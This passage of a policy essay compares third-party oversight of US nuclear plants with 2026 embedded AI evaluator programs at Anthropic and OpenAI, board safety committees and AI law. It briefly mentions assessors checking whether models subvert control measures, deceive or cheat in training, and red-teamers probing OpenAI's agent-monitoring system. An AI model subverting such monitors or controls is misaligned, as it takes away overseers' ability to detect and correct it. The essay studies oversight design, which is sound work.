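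The NRC's second order, issued on 24 October 1996, dealt with the treatment of workers. The agency had been receiving an average of 42 allegations a year from Millstone. The order (*Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight*, 1996) required NU to write a plan for handling safety concerns and preventing retaliation, and to hire a third party to monitor how it carried out the plan.

NU paid the monitor but had limited influence over who was chosen. NU had 30 days to propose an organisation, which the NRC could reject. The organisation could not include anyone who had been directly involved in the activities it would oversee. Once approved, the monitor had another 30 days to write an oversight plan, which also needed the NRC's approval. The NRC arranged for the public to comment on the plan at one or more meetings near the plant.

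The monitor's staff had "unfettered site access" once they had passed the usual security checks. They could observe NU employees at work, redo technical reviews, investigate claims of harassment and survey employees. They had to report their findings to NU and the NRC at the same time, at least every three months, so NU could not ask for a softer version before the NRC saw it. NU also had to respond to every recommendation.

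The order set out what the monitor should do when workers brought it complaints. The monitor would first encourage the worker to tell NU or, if the worker refused, the NRC. If the worker refused both, the monitor would accept the complaint and pass it straight to the NRC. The monitor had to protect the worker's identity from anyone who didn't need to know it, but could not withhold it from the NRC.

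The monitor could not order NU to do anything, but it had influence because the NRC controlled the restart. NU was losing revenue every day the reactors stayed shut, and a bad quarterly report from the monitor could make the NRC's commissioners less willing to let the reactors run.

### How the oversight at Millstone ended

The NRC approved Little Harbor Consultants as the monitor. Its contract barred it from working at any NU facility for 12 months after the order closed. *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight* (Travers, 1999) says this was to keep the firm from writing overly positive reports in the hope of getting more work.

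Disputes continued after Little Harbor arrived. In the summer of 1997, a new case of possible retaliation arose among staff who worked on motor-operated valves. Both NU and Little Harbor reviewed it, and the NRC was still considering penalties more than a year later. Unlike in earlier years, someone outside NU's management examined the case soon after it arose.

The NRC let one reactor restart in the summer of 1998 but kept the monitor, Little Harbor, in place. Over the following months, NRC staff visited about every three weeks and carried out two evaluations, each lasting a week. After the first, in August, they listed eight matters they still wanted to follow, including a coming management reorganisation and NU's plans for replacing the monitor. By October they judged progress on all eight adequate. In November Little Harbor said it would support an NRC decision that its oversight was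 no longer needed, and in December the NRC held a public meeting near the plant to ask residents for their views.

In January 1999 the NRC's staff recommended closing the order. The order required oversight to continue until NU's performance showed, to the NRC's satisfaction, that NU had corrected the original conditions. Commissioner Merrifield was one of those who agreed to close it, and he relied partly on NU's promise to keep commissioning outside audits (*Commissioner Merrifield's Comments on SECY-99-010*, 1999).

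NU wanted Little Harbor to do some of that work, which meant lifting the 12-month ban. Travers had no objection, because the firm had been suitably critical for 20 months and several local people wanted it to stay. The decision was reasonable for a firm that had already proved itself, but it weakened the rule for the next monitor, who might now expect such a ban to be lifted if the client is pleased at the end.

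### Yearly assessments at Davis-Besse

The NRC used a lighter arrangement at Davis-Besse, where the owner, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company (FENOC), had missed years of corrosion. On 8 March 2004 the agency allowed the reactor to restart and ordered FENOC to get annual outside assessments (NRC 2004).

In November 2003, FENOC overconfidently told the NRC that the plant was ready to run safely, apart from a few remaining jobs. Equipment problems and faults found in NRC inspections then delayed the December meeting about the restart. NRC's *Confirmatory Order Modifying License* (2004) cites this as further evidence that FENOC was poor at assessing itself, though it acknowledges the company had since improved.

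FENOC had to hire outside organisations to assess its operations, engineering, safety culture, and system for finding and correcting faults. These assessments were due by the end of 2004 and then annually for five years. At least 90 days before each one, FENOC had to tell the NRC who the assessors were, what qualified them and what they would examine. Within 45 days after each assessment, it had to send the NRC all the results and a plan for dealing with any problems.

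The order did not explicitly give the NRC the power to approve the assessors, though 90 days was long enough for it to object. FENOC could also study a bad result for up to six weeks before the NRC received it. These terms were weaker than Millstone's, and they suited a plant whose managers had already spent two years repairing it under close supervision. FENOC consented to the terms and gave up its right to a hearing.

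The first engineering assessment took place from 10 to 22 October 2004. FENOC's *Confirmatory Order Independent Assessment* is 56 pages long, and the company filed it with a list of commitments and a due date for each. According to the NRC, a cross-section of employees heard the results of the safety-culture assessment in a formal presentation. AI companies could easily do the same. Employees know whether an assessor has described their workplace accurately, and they are more likely to talk to the next assessor if they have heard the last one criticise management directly.

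The arrangement ended in September 2009, when the NRC concluded that FENOC had met the order's conditions. By then the agency had reviewed 20 assessments, checked the assessors' credentials and carried out its own inspections, as NEI Magazine reports.

### Outsiders who stay

Millstone and Davis-Besse were exceptional cases, but every operating US plant has resident inspectors, NRC employees who work at the site full-time. The licensee must give them office space and the same immediate access to the plant that its regular employees have. The licensee's staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming, so an inspector can walk into a control room at three in the morning and see an ordinary night shift. The NRC publishes the inspectors' findings.

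Inspectors may not own shares in the companies they inspect, and the NRC has traditionally moved them to another site after several years so they don't become too friendly with the staff. Licensees pay for most of the inspections through fees that the NRC sets. A plant manager who dislikes an inspector can complain to the agency but can't cancel the fee or dismiss the inspector.

The Diablo Canyon plant in California has another permanent outside monitor, the Diablo Canyon Independent Safety Committee, which the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) created in 1988. Under the California Legislature's *Public Utilities Code section 712.1*, the committee has three members, all experts. The governor, the attorney general and the chair of the state's energy commission each appoint one member from the CPUC president's nominees. According to the CPUC, members serve staggered three-year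 terms. Because the appointments are split and the terms are staggered, no single official can replace the whole committee at once.

The committee examines the plant every year and may make extra visits. Residents can attend its public meetings, hear PG&E's engineers explain a fault, and ask questions. It sends its findings each year to PG&E, the legislature, the governor, the NRC and two state commissions, and PG&E must send a response to the same bodies. PG&E doesn't have to accept the advice, but it can't disband the committee, which will exist at least until the plant has closed and all its spent fuel is in dry storage.

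This is probably the easiest of the nuclear arrangements for a state to copy. A legislature could set up a similar committee for an AI company without creating a licensing agency or deciding in advance which models are too dangerous. But the members would have to see much confidential material and could discuss only part of it in public.

### METR at Anthropic

The AI arrangements of late 2026 began with a September essay in which Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access and called on other frontier companies to do the same. The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei cited bank supervision as a precedent, because some regulators place supervisors inside the banks they oversee.

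On 15 October Anthropic announced it had begun giving this access to a team from METR, the nonprofit that had also examined the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. It adds that Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early discussions with Hugging Face.

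Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), in Ukrainian, gives the fullest account of the terms. METR's team can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories that Anthropic defined in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

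According to the headline of a French report, Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the company would not be able to silence the evaluators. The publication of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) three weeks later tested that claim. The METR report estimates how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, and its main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was free to share its most general conclusions about risk, but according to METR, Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it had aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

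Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this report, a broader right than the October announcement described. METR's staff had started work in August, so they may have been working under older terms. The next report should show whether the announcement's narrower categories make a difference.

METR used its right to describe the redactions and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can therefore see roughly how much is missing, but they still have to rely on METR's account of what the evidence showed. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since rivals would want details of how a company speeds up its research, but outsiders would need those same details to check a claim of this importance. Redactions on this scale are not inevitable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google,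 Meta and OpenAI, said that none of the companies had redacted anything important to its conclusions, except where noted.

METR's team was small for the job. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment from Anthropic except free use of the company's models, mostly to analyse data.

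Before the arrangement began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

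The point about social ties is fair but hard to act on, because most people who can evaluate a frontier model have worked or studied with the people who build them. Money is less of a worry, since METR's *Updates* records that it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't need fees from the companies it assesses. The objection about authority is the strongest, and it also undermines Amodei's comparison with banks. A bank supervisor reports to an agency that can restrict what the bank does, but METR's team reports to METR, which has no such power over AI companies.

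### OpenAI's four assessors

On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman responded to Anthropic's pledge by promising independent evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations, each with a limited assignment.

- **Apollo Research** is to investigate whether models try to subvert the measures that keep them under control, and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months.
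- **METR** is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. Within the agreed access, it sets its own priorities.
- **Transluce** is to review how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff will work on site for six weeks.
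- **Goodfire** is to study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers make them safer.

Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's than a monitor's, as Mowshowitz also observes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). The other three have more independent assignments. OpenAI gives assessors some of the resources its researchers use, including unreleased models, training data and monitoring records, depending on what each assessment needs.

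Critics objected mainly to the limits on talking to staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four could read Slack, the messaging system where staff discuss their work. Apollo's assessors can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

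OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, which it chose because they matter most for checking safety claims.

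Suppose an engineer tells an Apollo assessor that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Under the process for official statements, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for instance from logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule has a sensible purpose, since an engineer may be wrong or may have seen only part of what happened. But an engineer at Millstone could have told the monitor about a similar problem in confidence, and the monitor would have passed it to the NRC without asking NU to confirm anything.

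The approved list is harder to justify. OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees weeks earlier, and one said his dealings with METR were the reason. Whatever the truth about those dismissals, an employee who isn't on the list might well decide that talking to an assessor isn't worth the risk. OpenAI could reduce that risk considerably by letting any employee speak to an assessor in private and promising in writing not to ask who had done so.

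Companies have grounds for caution about giving outsiders access. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Outside specialists can also be productive on narrow assignments, which may not require reading anyone's messages. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses.

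But a narrow assignment is a poor way to find out whether a company has overlooked something. Mowshowitz welcomes the program because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, and he accepts that it may satisfy the Accord, but he maintains that it falls short of Altman's promise. By early December Apollo, one of the assessors, was making a related complaint. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, possibly too much to determine whether models could act against users. Nightingale's researchers also doubted that Apollo could reach a definitive finding.

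### The terms side by side

| | Who appoints | Who pays | Access | Publication | Power to compel | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millstone design check | NU hires, under an NRC order | NU | Selected plant systems and their records | Results go to the NRC | None itself, but the NRC controls the restart | When the check is complete |
| Millstone concerns monitor | NU proposes, NRC approves | NU | Whole site | Reports go to NU and the NRC together | NU must answer each recommendation; the NRC controls the restart | When the NRC is satisfied |
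| Davis-Besse assessors | FENOC, with 90 days' notice to the NRC | FENOC | Four subjects, once a year | All results go to the NRC within 45 days | FENOC must file plans to fix problems | After the yearly assessments the order requires |
| NRC resident inspectors | NRC | NRC, mostly from licensees' fees | Same as plant employees, unannounced | NRC publishes findings | NRC can fine the licensee or shut the plant | While the plant operates |
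| Diablo Canyon committee | Three state officials | Funding secured by the state's utility regulator | Yearly examination and extra visits | Public meetings and an annual report | PG&E must respond every year | After closure, once the spent fuel is in dry storage |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | No fee; Anthropic supplies free model use | Close to that of its own risk assessors | METR publishes; Anthropic can redact | None | When Anthropic or METR chooses |
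| OpenAI's assessors | OpenAI | OpenAI supplies tools and computing power | Set for each assignment | Assessors publish; OpenAI can request redactions | None | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |

### When the company can end the arrangement

Whether a company pays its monitor is a poor indicator of the monitor's independence. NU paid Little Harbor, and the NRC still found the firm suitably critical. METR takes no money from Anthropic, but its position is weaker than Little Harbor's was because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access, while NU could not dismiss Little Harbor.

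That weakness can affect a report before anyone writes it. METR needs access to frontier models for its research, so losing Anthropic's cooperation would hurt it even though no fee is at stake. Its staff may be honest and still choose the milder of two defensible wordings. Little Harbor's contract addressed a version of this problem by ruling out more work. A similar ban would make little sense for METR, because its usefulness depends on returning repeatedly to the same few companies.

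A fixed end date creates a different problem. Little Harbor stayed until conditions improved, so NU had a reason to improve them. Transluce is due to leave OpenAI after six weeks whatever it finds. If it discovers in the fifth week that an important test has been giving false reassurance, it will need OpenAI's agreement to stay and see whether anyone fixes the test. OpenAI might well agree, but a company with more to hide would be less likely to.

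Defenders of the voluntary programs can argue that publicity protects evaluators. If Anthropic expelled METR after a critical report, METR could say so publicly, and a newly listed company would have to explain itself to investors as well as journalists. This probably does protect METR from expulsion, but it is less useful against gradual restriction, where documents arrive late and each assignment is narrower than the last. Apollo's right to describe the limits on its work is the best protection the AI programs have against this, and Apollo made OpenAI's restrictions public less than three weeks after the pilot was announced. But Apollo will need OpenAI's cooperation to regain any of the access it lost.

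Voluntary programs can also start earlier than the nuclear orders did, which is a real advantage. Complaints about Millstone had accumulated for years before the NRC imposed a monitor, whereas METR was working inside Anthropic before any regulator had the authority to send it there. A company that invites evaluators in probably also gets more willing cooperation from its staff. Legislators should keep this advantage by letting companies choose evaluators from an approved list but not dismiss them.

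### Whether a board committee could hire the evaluator

Without legislation, the nearest substitute is for the board's safety committee to hire the evaluator. The committee would choose the organisation, agree on its assignment, receive its reports and decide whether to renew the contract. Executives would have to cooperate with the evaluator and could not dismiss it.

The committee could also read evidence withheld from the public. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence to keep it from competitors, but that reason doesn't apply to Anthropic's own directors. They could read it in full, ask METR how else it might be interpreted, and judge whether the redactions were broader than necessary. OpenAI's committee, the SSC, could do more because it can halt a release. If it refused to approve a model until management had answered an evaluator's findings, it would have something like the NRC's control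 over the Millstone restart.

In May 1996 the Nuclear Committee of NU's board set up an advisory team to evaluate the company's nuclear program. Another team working for the company reported in July that top managers had failed to lead effectively, a finding that the NRC later repeated in its order. So people working for a company can be blunt about its leaders. In October the NRC still required a monitor, subject to its own approval. NU's own reviews had been reaching similar conclusions since 1991, and management had not acted on them in a coordinated way, so another candid report to the board would not have reassured the NRC much.

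An AI company's committee would therefore need to secure more than a good report. A contract could include these terms, most of which come from the nuclear orders:

- The evaluator serves for at least two years, and the committee can dismiss it earlier only for a reason it gives in writing.
- Reports go to the committee and to management on the same day.
- Management answers every recommendation within 45 days and gives a date for each repair.
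- The evaluator can speak to any employee in private, and the committee settles disputes over access or redactions.
- The evaluator can publish its conclusions and say what it was unable to examine.
- The evaluator does no other paid work for the company during the contract or for a year afterwards, and nobody can waive this.

The right to publish matters because directors have interests of their own. A committee that has approved a series of releases may not want the public to learn that the tests behind them were flawed. If the evaluator reported only to the directors, in confidence, outsiders could learn less than they now do from METR.

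Even with all these terms, the company would be employing its own monitor, and the full board could replace the committee. OpenAI and Anthropic could each solve much of this problem by involving someone outside management in any decision to dismiss the evaluator. OpenAI could promise to notify the attorneys general of California and Delaware first, adding to its existing agreements with them. Anthropic could require the consent of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The founder-controlled companies, Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX, have no comparable body, so a committee's evaluator would be least secure there.

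The Accord's deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before its deadline for board committees to meet, so executives will probably choose many of the first auditors. A committee could take over the contract at its first meeting, keep the auditor if it was satisfied, and rewrite the terms on access and dismissal. OpenAI's committee would have a conflict of interest if it wanted to hire METR. METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, is now an SSC member. He could advise the other members on what an evaluator should examine and leave the choice of evaluator to them.

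## The licensing regulator behind nuclear oversight

A board committee can hire its own evaluator and insist that management answer the findings, but the full board can still overrule the committee. At a nuclear plant, the NRC's authority backs up the company's internal reviewers. US power reactors need an NRC licence to operate, so when a review group warns that a plant has departed from its licence, managers know that a federal agency could find the same thing and close the plant. No American AI company needs a licence to train or release a model.

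### What the licence adds

The operating limits in a reactor's licence are legally binding. Directors can't vote to relax them, and a manager who wants an exception, such as more time to repair a pump, has to ask the NRC. An AI company can usually rewrite the limits in its own safety framework.

To enforce a licence, the NRC's inspectors cite the company for violations, and the agency can fine it more than $300,000 a day for each one. The NRC can also issue an order that adds new requirements, as it did when it imposed the monitor at Millstone, or, at its most severe, closes the plant. If public safety is at stake, an order can take effect at once, and the company has to comply even if it contests the order.

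The NRC needs a reason to shut down a running reactor. Once it has ordered a shutdown, the company has to show that it has dealt with the causes of the order, and it loses money every day until it does.

At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, this pressure helped change the company's leadership. On 24 March 1987 the NRC heard that control room operators had been sleeping on duty, and a week later it ordered the plant's one running reactor shut down within 36 hours, according to NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987). The owner, Philadelphia Electric, could not restart the plant without an approved plan. NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) recounts that the company's first plan mostly blamed the plant's managers, training and culture. The NRC suspended its review because the plan did not address the company's inability to find its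 own problems. In the next version, the company admitted that corporate management had failed to see how serious the situation was. In March 1988 the chairman and the president retired. The company also created a separate nuclear division, added three outsiders to its off-site review board, and set up a nuclear committee of directors with outside advisers.

Besides the order, the directors faced pressure from INPO, whose president had sent them a report on the plant that January. But milder measures had failed. An NRC inspector had seen an operator apparently asleep in June 1985, and by mid-1986 the agency had issued or proposed four fines for violations that involved staff errors. The commissioners let the plant restart in 1989. By then the shutdown had cost the company about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*, roughly 200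 times the $1.25 million fine that came with it.

The GAO, Congress's audit office, reviewed how the NRC decides on reactor restarts. Its report, *Nuclear Regulation* (1989), concluded that the NRC's actions appeared reasonable but that the agency needed criteria for them. An AI company's committee also needs criteria for lifting a hold, or managers won't know what to fix.

### How the NRC's response grows with the problem

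The NRC seldom has to close a plant. Since 2000 it has used the Reactor Oversight Process, which sets out in advance how the agency will respond as a plant's results get worse. The results come from inspection findings and from performance indicators that companies submit every quarter, and the NRC rates each one green, white, yellow or red.

The ratings use numerical thresholds where possible. A plant's rate of unplanned shutdowns is rated white above three per 7,000 hours of operation, yellow above six and red above 25. For many equipment faults, analysts estimate how much the fault raised the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. An increase of less than one in a million is green, up to one in 100,000 is white, up to one in 10,000 is yellow, and anything larger is red.

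These colours place the plant in one of five columns. The table follows the current rules, which NRC (2026) issued in May.

| Column | What puts a plant there | What the NRC expects of the company | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Licensee response | Only green results, or white findings that the company identified itself | Fix faults through its own system | Baseline inspections |
| 2. Regulatory response | Any other white results | Find the causes, including any that several faults share | Inspects the company's analysis |
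| 3. Degraded performance | One yellow result | Also examine whether its safety culture contributed | Checks independently how far the problem extends, and holds a public meeting |
| 4. Multiple or repetitive degradation | Two or more yellow results, or one red | Hire a third party to assess its safety culture, and meet the commissioners, normally within six months | Inspects broadly, sets written conditions for leaving the column, and considers further orders |
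| 5. Unacceptable performance | The NRC lacks reasonable assurance that the company can or will protect the public | Keep the reactor shut and get a third-party assessment | Orders a shutdown and supervises any restart |

A company can't leave a column just by waiting. A serious finding counts from the start of the quarter in which inspectors first raised it until they are satisfied with the company's response. Two yellow findings that overlap for a few weeks can therefore put a plant in the fourth column, even if the company resolves the older one before the NRC finishes rating the newer one.

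NRC (2026) placed 90 of the country's 95 reactors in the top column for 2025, five in the second and none lower. Union of Concerned Scientists (2011) calculated that nearly 20% of reactors had spent at least 40% of the system's first decade under extra supervision, and argued that an effective program would have returned them to normal oversight sooner.

An AI company's board could adopt a similar scale without waiting for a regulator. It would lack the NRC's estimates of core damage, but it could rate the kinds of events that should trigger a report to its safety committee. If OpenAI had classed a compromised internal service as a red event and required the SSC's consent to resume tests after one, its staff could not have restarted the hacking tests on 7 July by themselves. Writing down the response beforehand would also save the person on call from arguing for a pause. However, the board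 could change its scale whenever it became inconvenient, whereas a utility's board cannot change the NRC's.

### What the law requires of AI companies

#### Federal government

The main federal measure in force is still the executive order of 2 June 2026, which sets up a voluntary 30-day review of models before release. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* that President Trump cancelled the signing of an earlier version in May because he feared it would weaken America's lead over China. The director of the National Security Agency leads the decision on which models qualify. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the voluntary approach but worried that so much discretion could let the government punish companies it was in dispute with.

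In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a stronger measure, a bill that would have come fairly close to requiring a licence. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the bill would oblige developers of the most capable models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The commerce secretary might also get the power to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

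The negotiators disagreed about who would run the safety tests, and the draft would also have overridden state AI laws. The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). The six companies signed the Accord the same day.

The House has not got much further. A bill introduced in July would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Eleven AI bills got through committee over the summer, including one that would require incident reports and outside audits, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In early December, frontier developers still had no federal duty to submit a model for safety review.

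#### California and New York

California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers and requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks. Developers must also report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours of identifying it. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and private individuals can't sue under the act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

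The bill New York's legislature first passed would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the legislature agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The final version does not include the ban.

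These fines are small, since a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer above SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold. A week's delay to an important model could easily cost more. New York's law may still become the more important of the two, because it creates an office that can write further rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The office is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers and has long experience examining reluctant companies.

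#### European Union

The European Union has more power than either state. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, *Catastrophic Liability*, 2025). Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU. But developers don't need permission to release a model, so the Commission would normally act after people had started using it.

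The EU's code of practice sets out one way to comply with the act and gives boards specific duties. A company that signs it must assign oversight of systemic risks to a board committee or another suitable independent body. The board must also check that the people responsible for those risks have enough staff, money, information and computing power. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains these duties. Meta refused to sign but is still subject to the act. An SSC member could cite the code's rule on resources when asking for more staff.

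### Substitutes for a licence

The boards of American AI companies also face pressure from laws and contracts that weren't written to regulate AI safety. None of these gives anyone the NRC's combination of expertise, access and authority.

| Source of pressure | Who can act | How fast | Whether it can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC licence, for comparison | NRC | Within days | Yes, it can close a plant |
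| Agreements with attorneys general | California and Delaware, over OpenAI | Days for an emergency court order, often years for a judgment | Only through a court or the SSC |
| Directors' oversight duty | Shareholders | Usually years, after the harm | No |
| Securities disclosure | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and investors | Days for some disclosures, years for penalties | No |
| Insurance | Insurers | Usually at renewal | Only if a law or contract makes cover compulsory |
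| Government purchasing | Agencies that buy AI | Days to months | No, but it can cost the company a major customer |

#### Attorneys general

OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general come closest to a licence. If executives released a model that the SSC had put on hold, either state could ask a court to intervene. But the agreements mainly establish who makes the decision and set few requirements for how safe a model has to be. OpenAI might therefore comply with them fully even if the SSC approved a dangerous model after a poor review.

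The states have no similar leverage over Anthropic or Google because they have no reorganisation to approve, although an attorney general can sue any company under general state law. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face incident asks for an injunction, which could restrict what OpenAI does next, but the lawsuit could not have prevented the break-in. A company that wanted to show it was serious could offer its state a binding agreement on hold powers and evaluator access without waiting for a reorganisation or a scandal.

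#### The duty to oversee

Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, Alphabet and the for-profit arm of OpenAI, requires directors to make a good-faith effort to oversee the company's main risks. In Marchand v. Barnhill (2019), the state's Supreme Court considered a shareholder's claim against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The court let the case proceed because the board appeared to have no system of its own for monitoring food safety. The board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject, and no rule requiring managers to report problems to directors.

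A lower Delaware court applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and did not ask for regular safety reports. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

These cases give directors of AI companies a personal reason to set up the committee that the Accord asks for. A board that never discussed whether its models could break into other companies' systems would look a lot like Blue Bell's. But shareholders have to show bad faith, not just carelessness. Directors whose committee meets regularly, keeps minutes and makes a terrible decision are probably safe from liability. Any damages normally go to the company rather than to the people it harmed. Delaware's rule doesn't apply to SpaceX because it moved its legal home to Texas in 2024.

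Blue Bell and Boeing also worked under detailed federal safety rules. Courts are more willing to blame directors for ignoring the company's legal obligations than for misjudging a business risk, so directors' duty of oversight is weakest where the government has written few rules. SB 53 helps a little by making large AI developers' own safety frameworks enforceable.

#### Investors, insurers and customers

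Under rules the SEC adopted in 2023, a listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. That could make a serious break-in public quickly, but a near miss that lost nobody any money might never have to be disclosed, even though a safety committee would learn a great deal from it. Investors can also sue over false statements, which gives a listed company a reason to keep what it tells shareholders about its safety reviews either accurate or too vague to be proved false.

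Kierans and colleagues argue that even voluntary standards have some legal force in the United States, because courts can use them to decide whether a company was negligent. They cite a 1932 case about a tugboat owner who lost a client's cargo for lack of a working radio. Most tugs had no radio, but the court still held the owner responsible because a radio cost so little compared with the cargo. An AI company could lose in court for ignoring the minimum standards it adopts under the Accord, and even meeting them might not protect it if a better safeguard was cheap.

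The threat of such lawsuits gives insurers a reason to look at how a company is run. Kierans and colleagues cite research by Decker and Rauhut, who found that insurers, credit-rating agencies and courts increasingly judge nuclear operators on their governance as a whole, not only on whether they meet the legal minimum. The law requires reactor owners to carry liability cover, but an AI company can go without cover for a catastrophe. Insurers also have few past AI losses to help them price such cover.

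Government buyers could move faster, because an agency would not need a new law to refuse models from any company whose evaluators lacked proper access. But buyers have their own priorities, and a large customer can press a company to drop a safeguard as easily as to add one. O'Brien mentions Anthropic's legal fight with the administration over a Pentagon contract, which arose from limits the company had placed on military use of its models.

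### The cost of licensing

Opponents of a licence for AI can point to what happened to nuclear construction. American utilities finished none of the reactors they ordered between 1974 and 1978. Safety rules changed during construction, especially after Three Mile Island, and owners paid interest on billions of dollars while crews redid the work. Utilities burned more coal instead, and smoke from its routine use killed people every year. A licence for AI could similarly delay medical research and other benefits while officials studied risks that might never materialise.

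In 1989 the NRC's staff considered the $5.5 billion Shoreham reactor, on Long Island, ready to run, and the NRC was prepared to license it. But its owner was about to sell it to New York State for $1, in return for permission to raise electricity prices, so that the state could dismantle it (Los Angeles Times). After Three Mile Island, federal rules required evacuation plans, and the state and county had refused to take part in them. The rules gave opponents a way to fight the plant, but the decision to abandon a finished reactor was political.

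Licensing was only one reason for the decline. Orders were collapsing before Three Mile Island because electricity demand was growing more slowly than utilities had expected and borrowing had become expensive. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia got their licences in 2012, under a process meant to settle most safety questions before construction. They still entered service about seven years late, in 2023 and 2024, and cost more than twice the original estimate. The builders had started before the detailed design was complete, and the main contractor went bankrupt. The objection is right that licensing made reactors more expensive, particularly when rules changed during construction, but licensing doesn't explain most of what went wrong at Vogtle.

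For AI, review time is a bigger problem than fees. The NRC listed among its 2025 achievements that it had completed the technical review of a construction permit for the company TerraPower within 18 months. Gomez and colleagues cite a pace of one major release every 110 days, at which an AI company would release about five models in that time. A regulator that tried to review each model like a new reactor would either stop development or approve models with little scrutiny.

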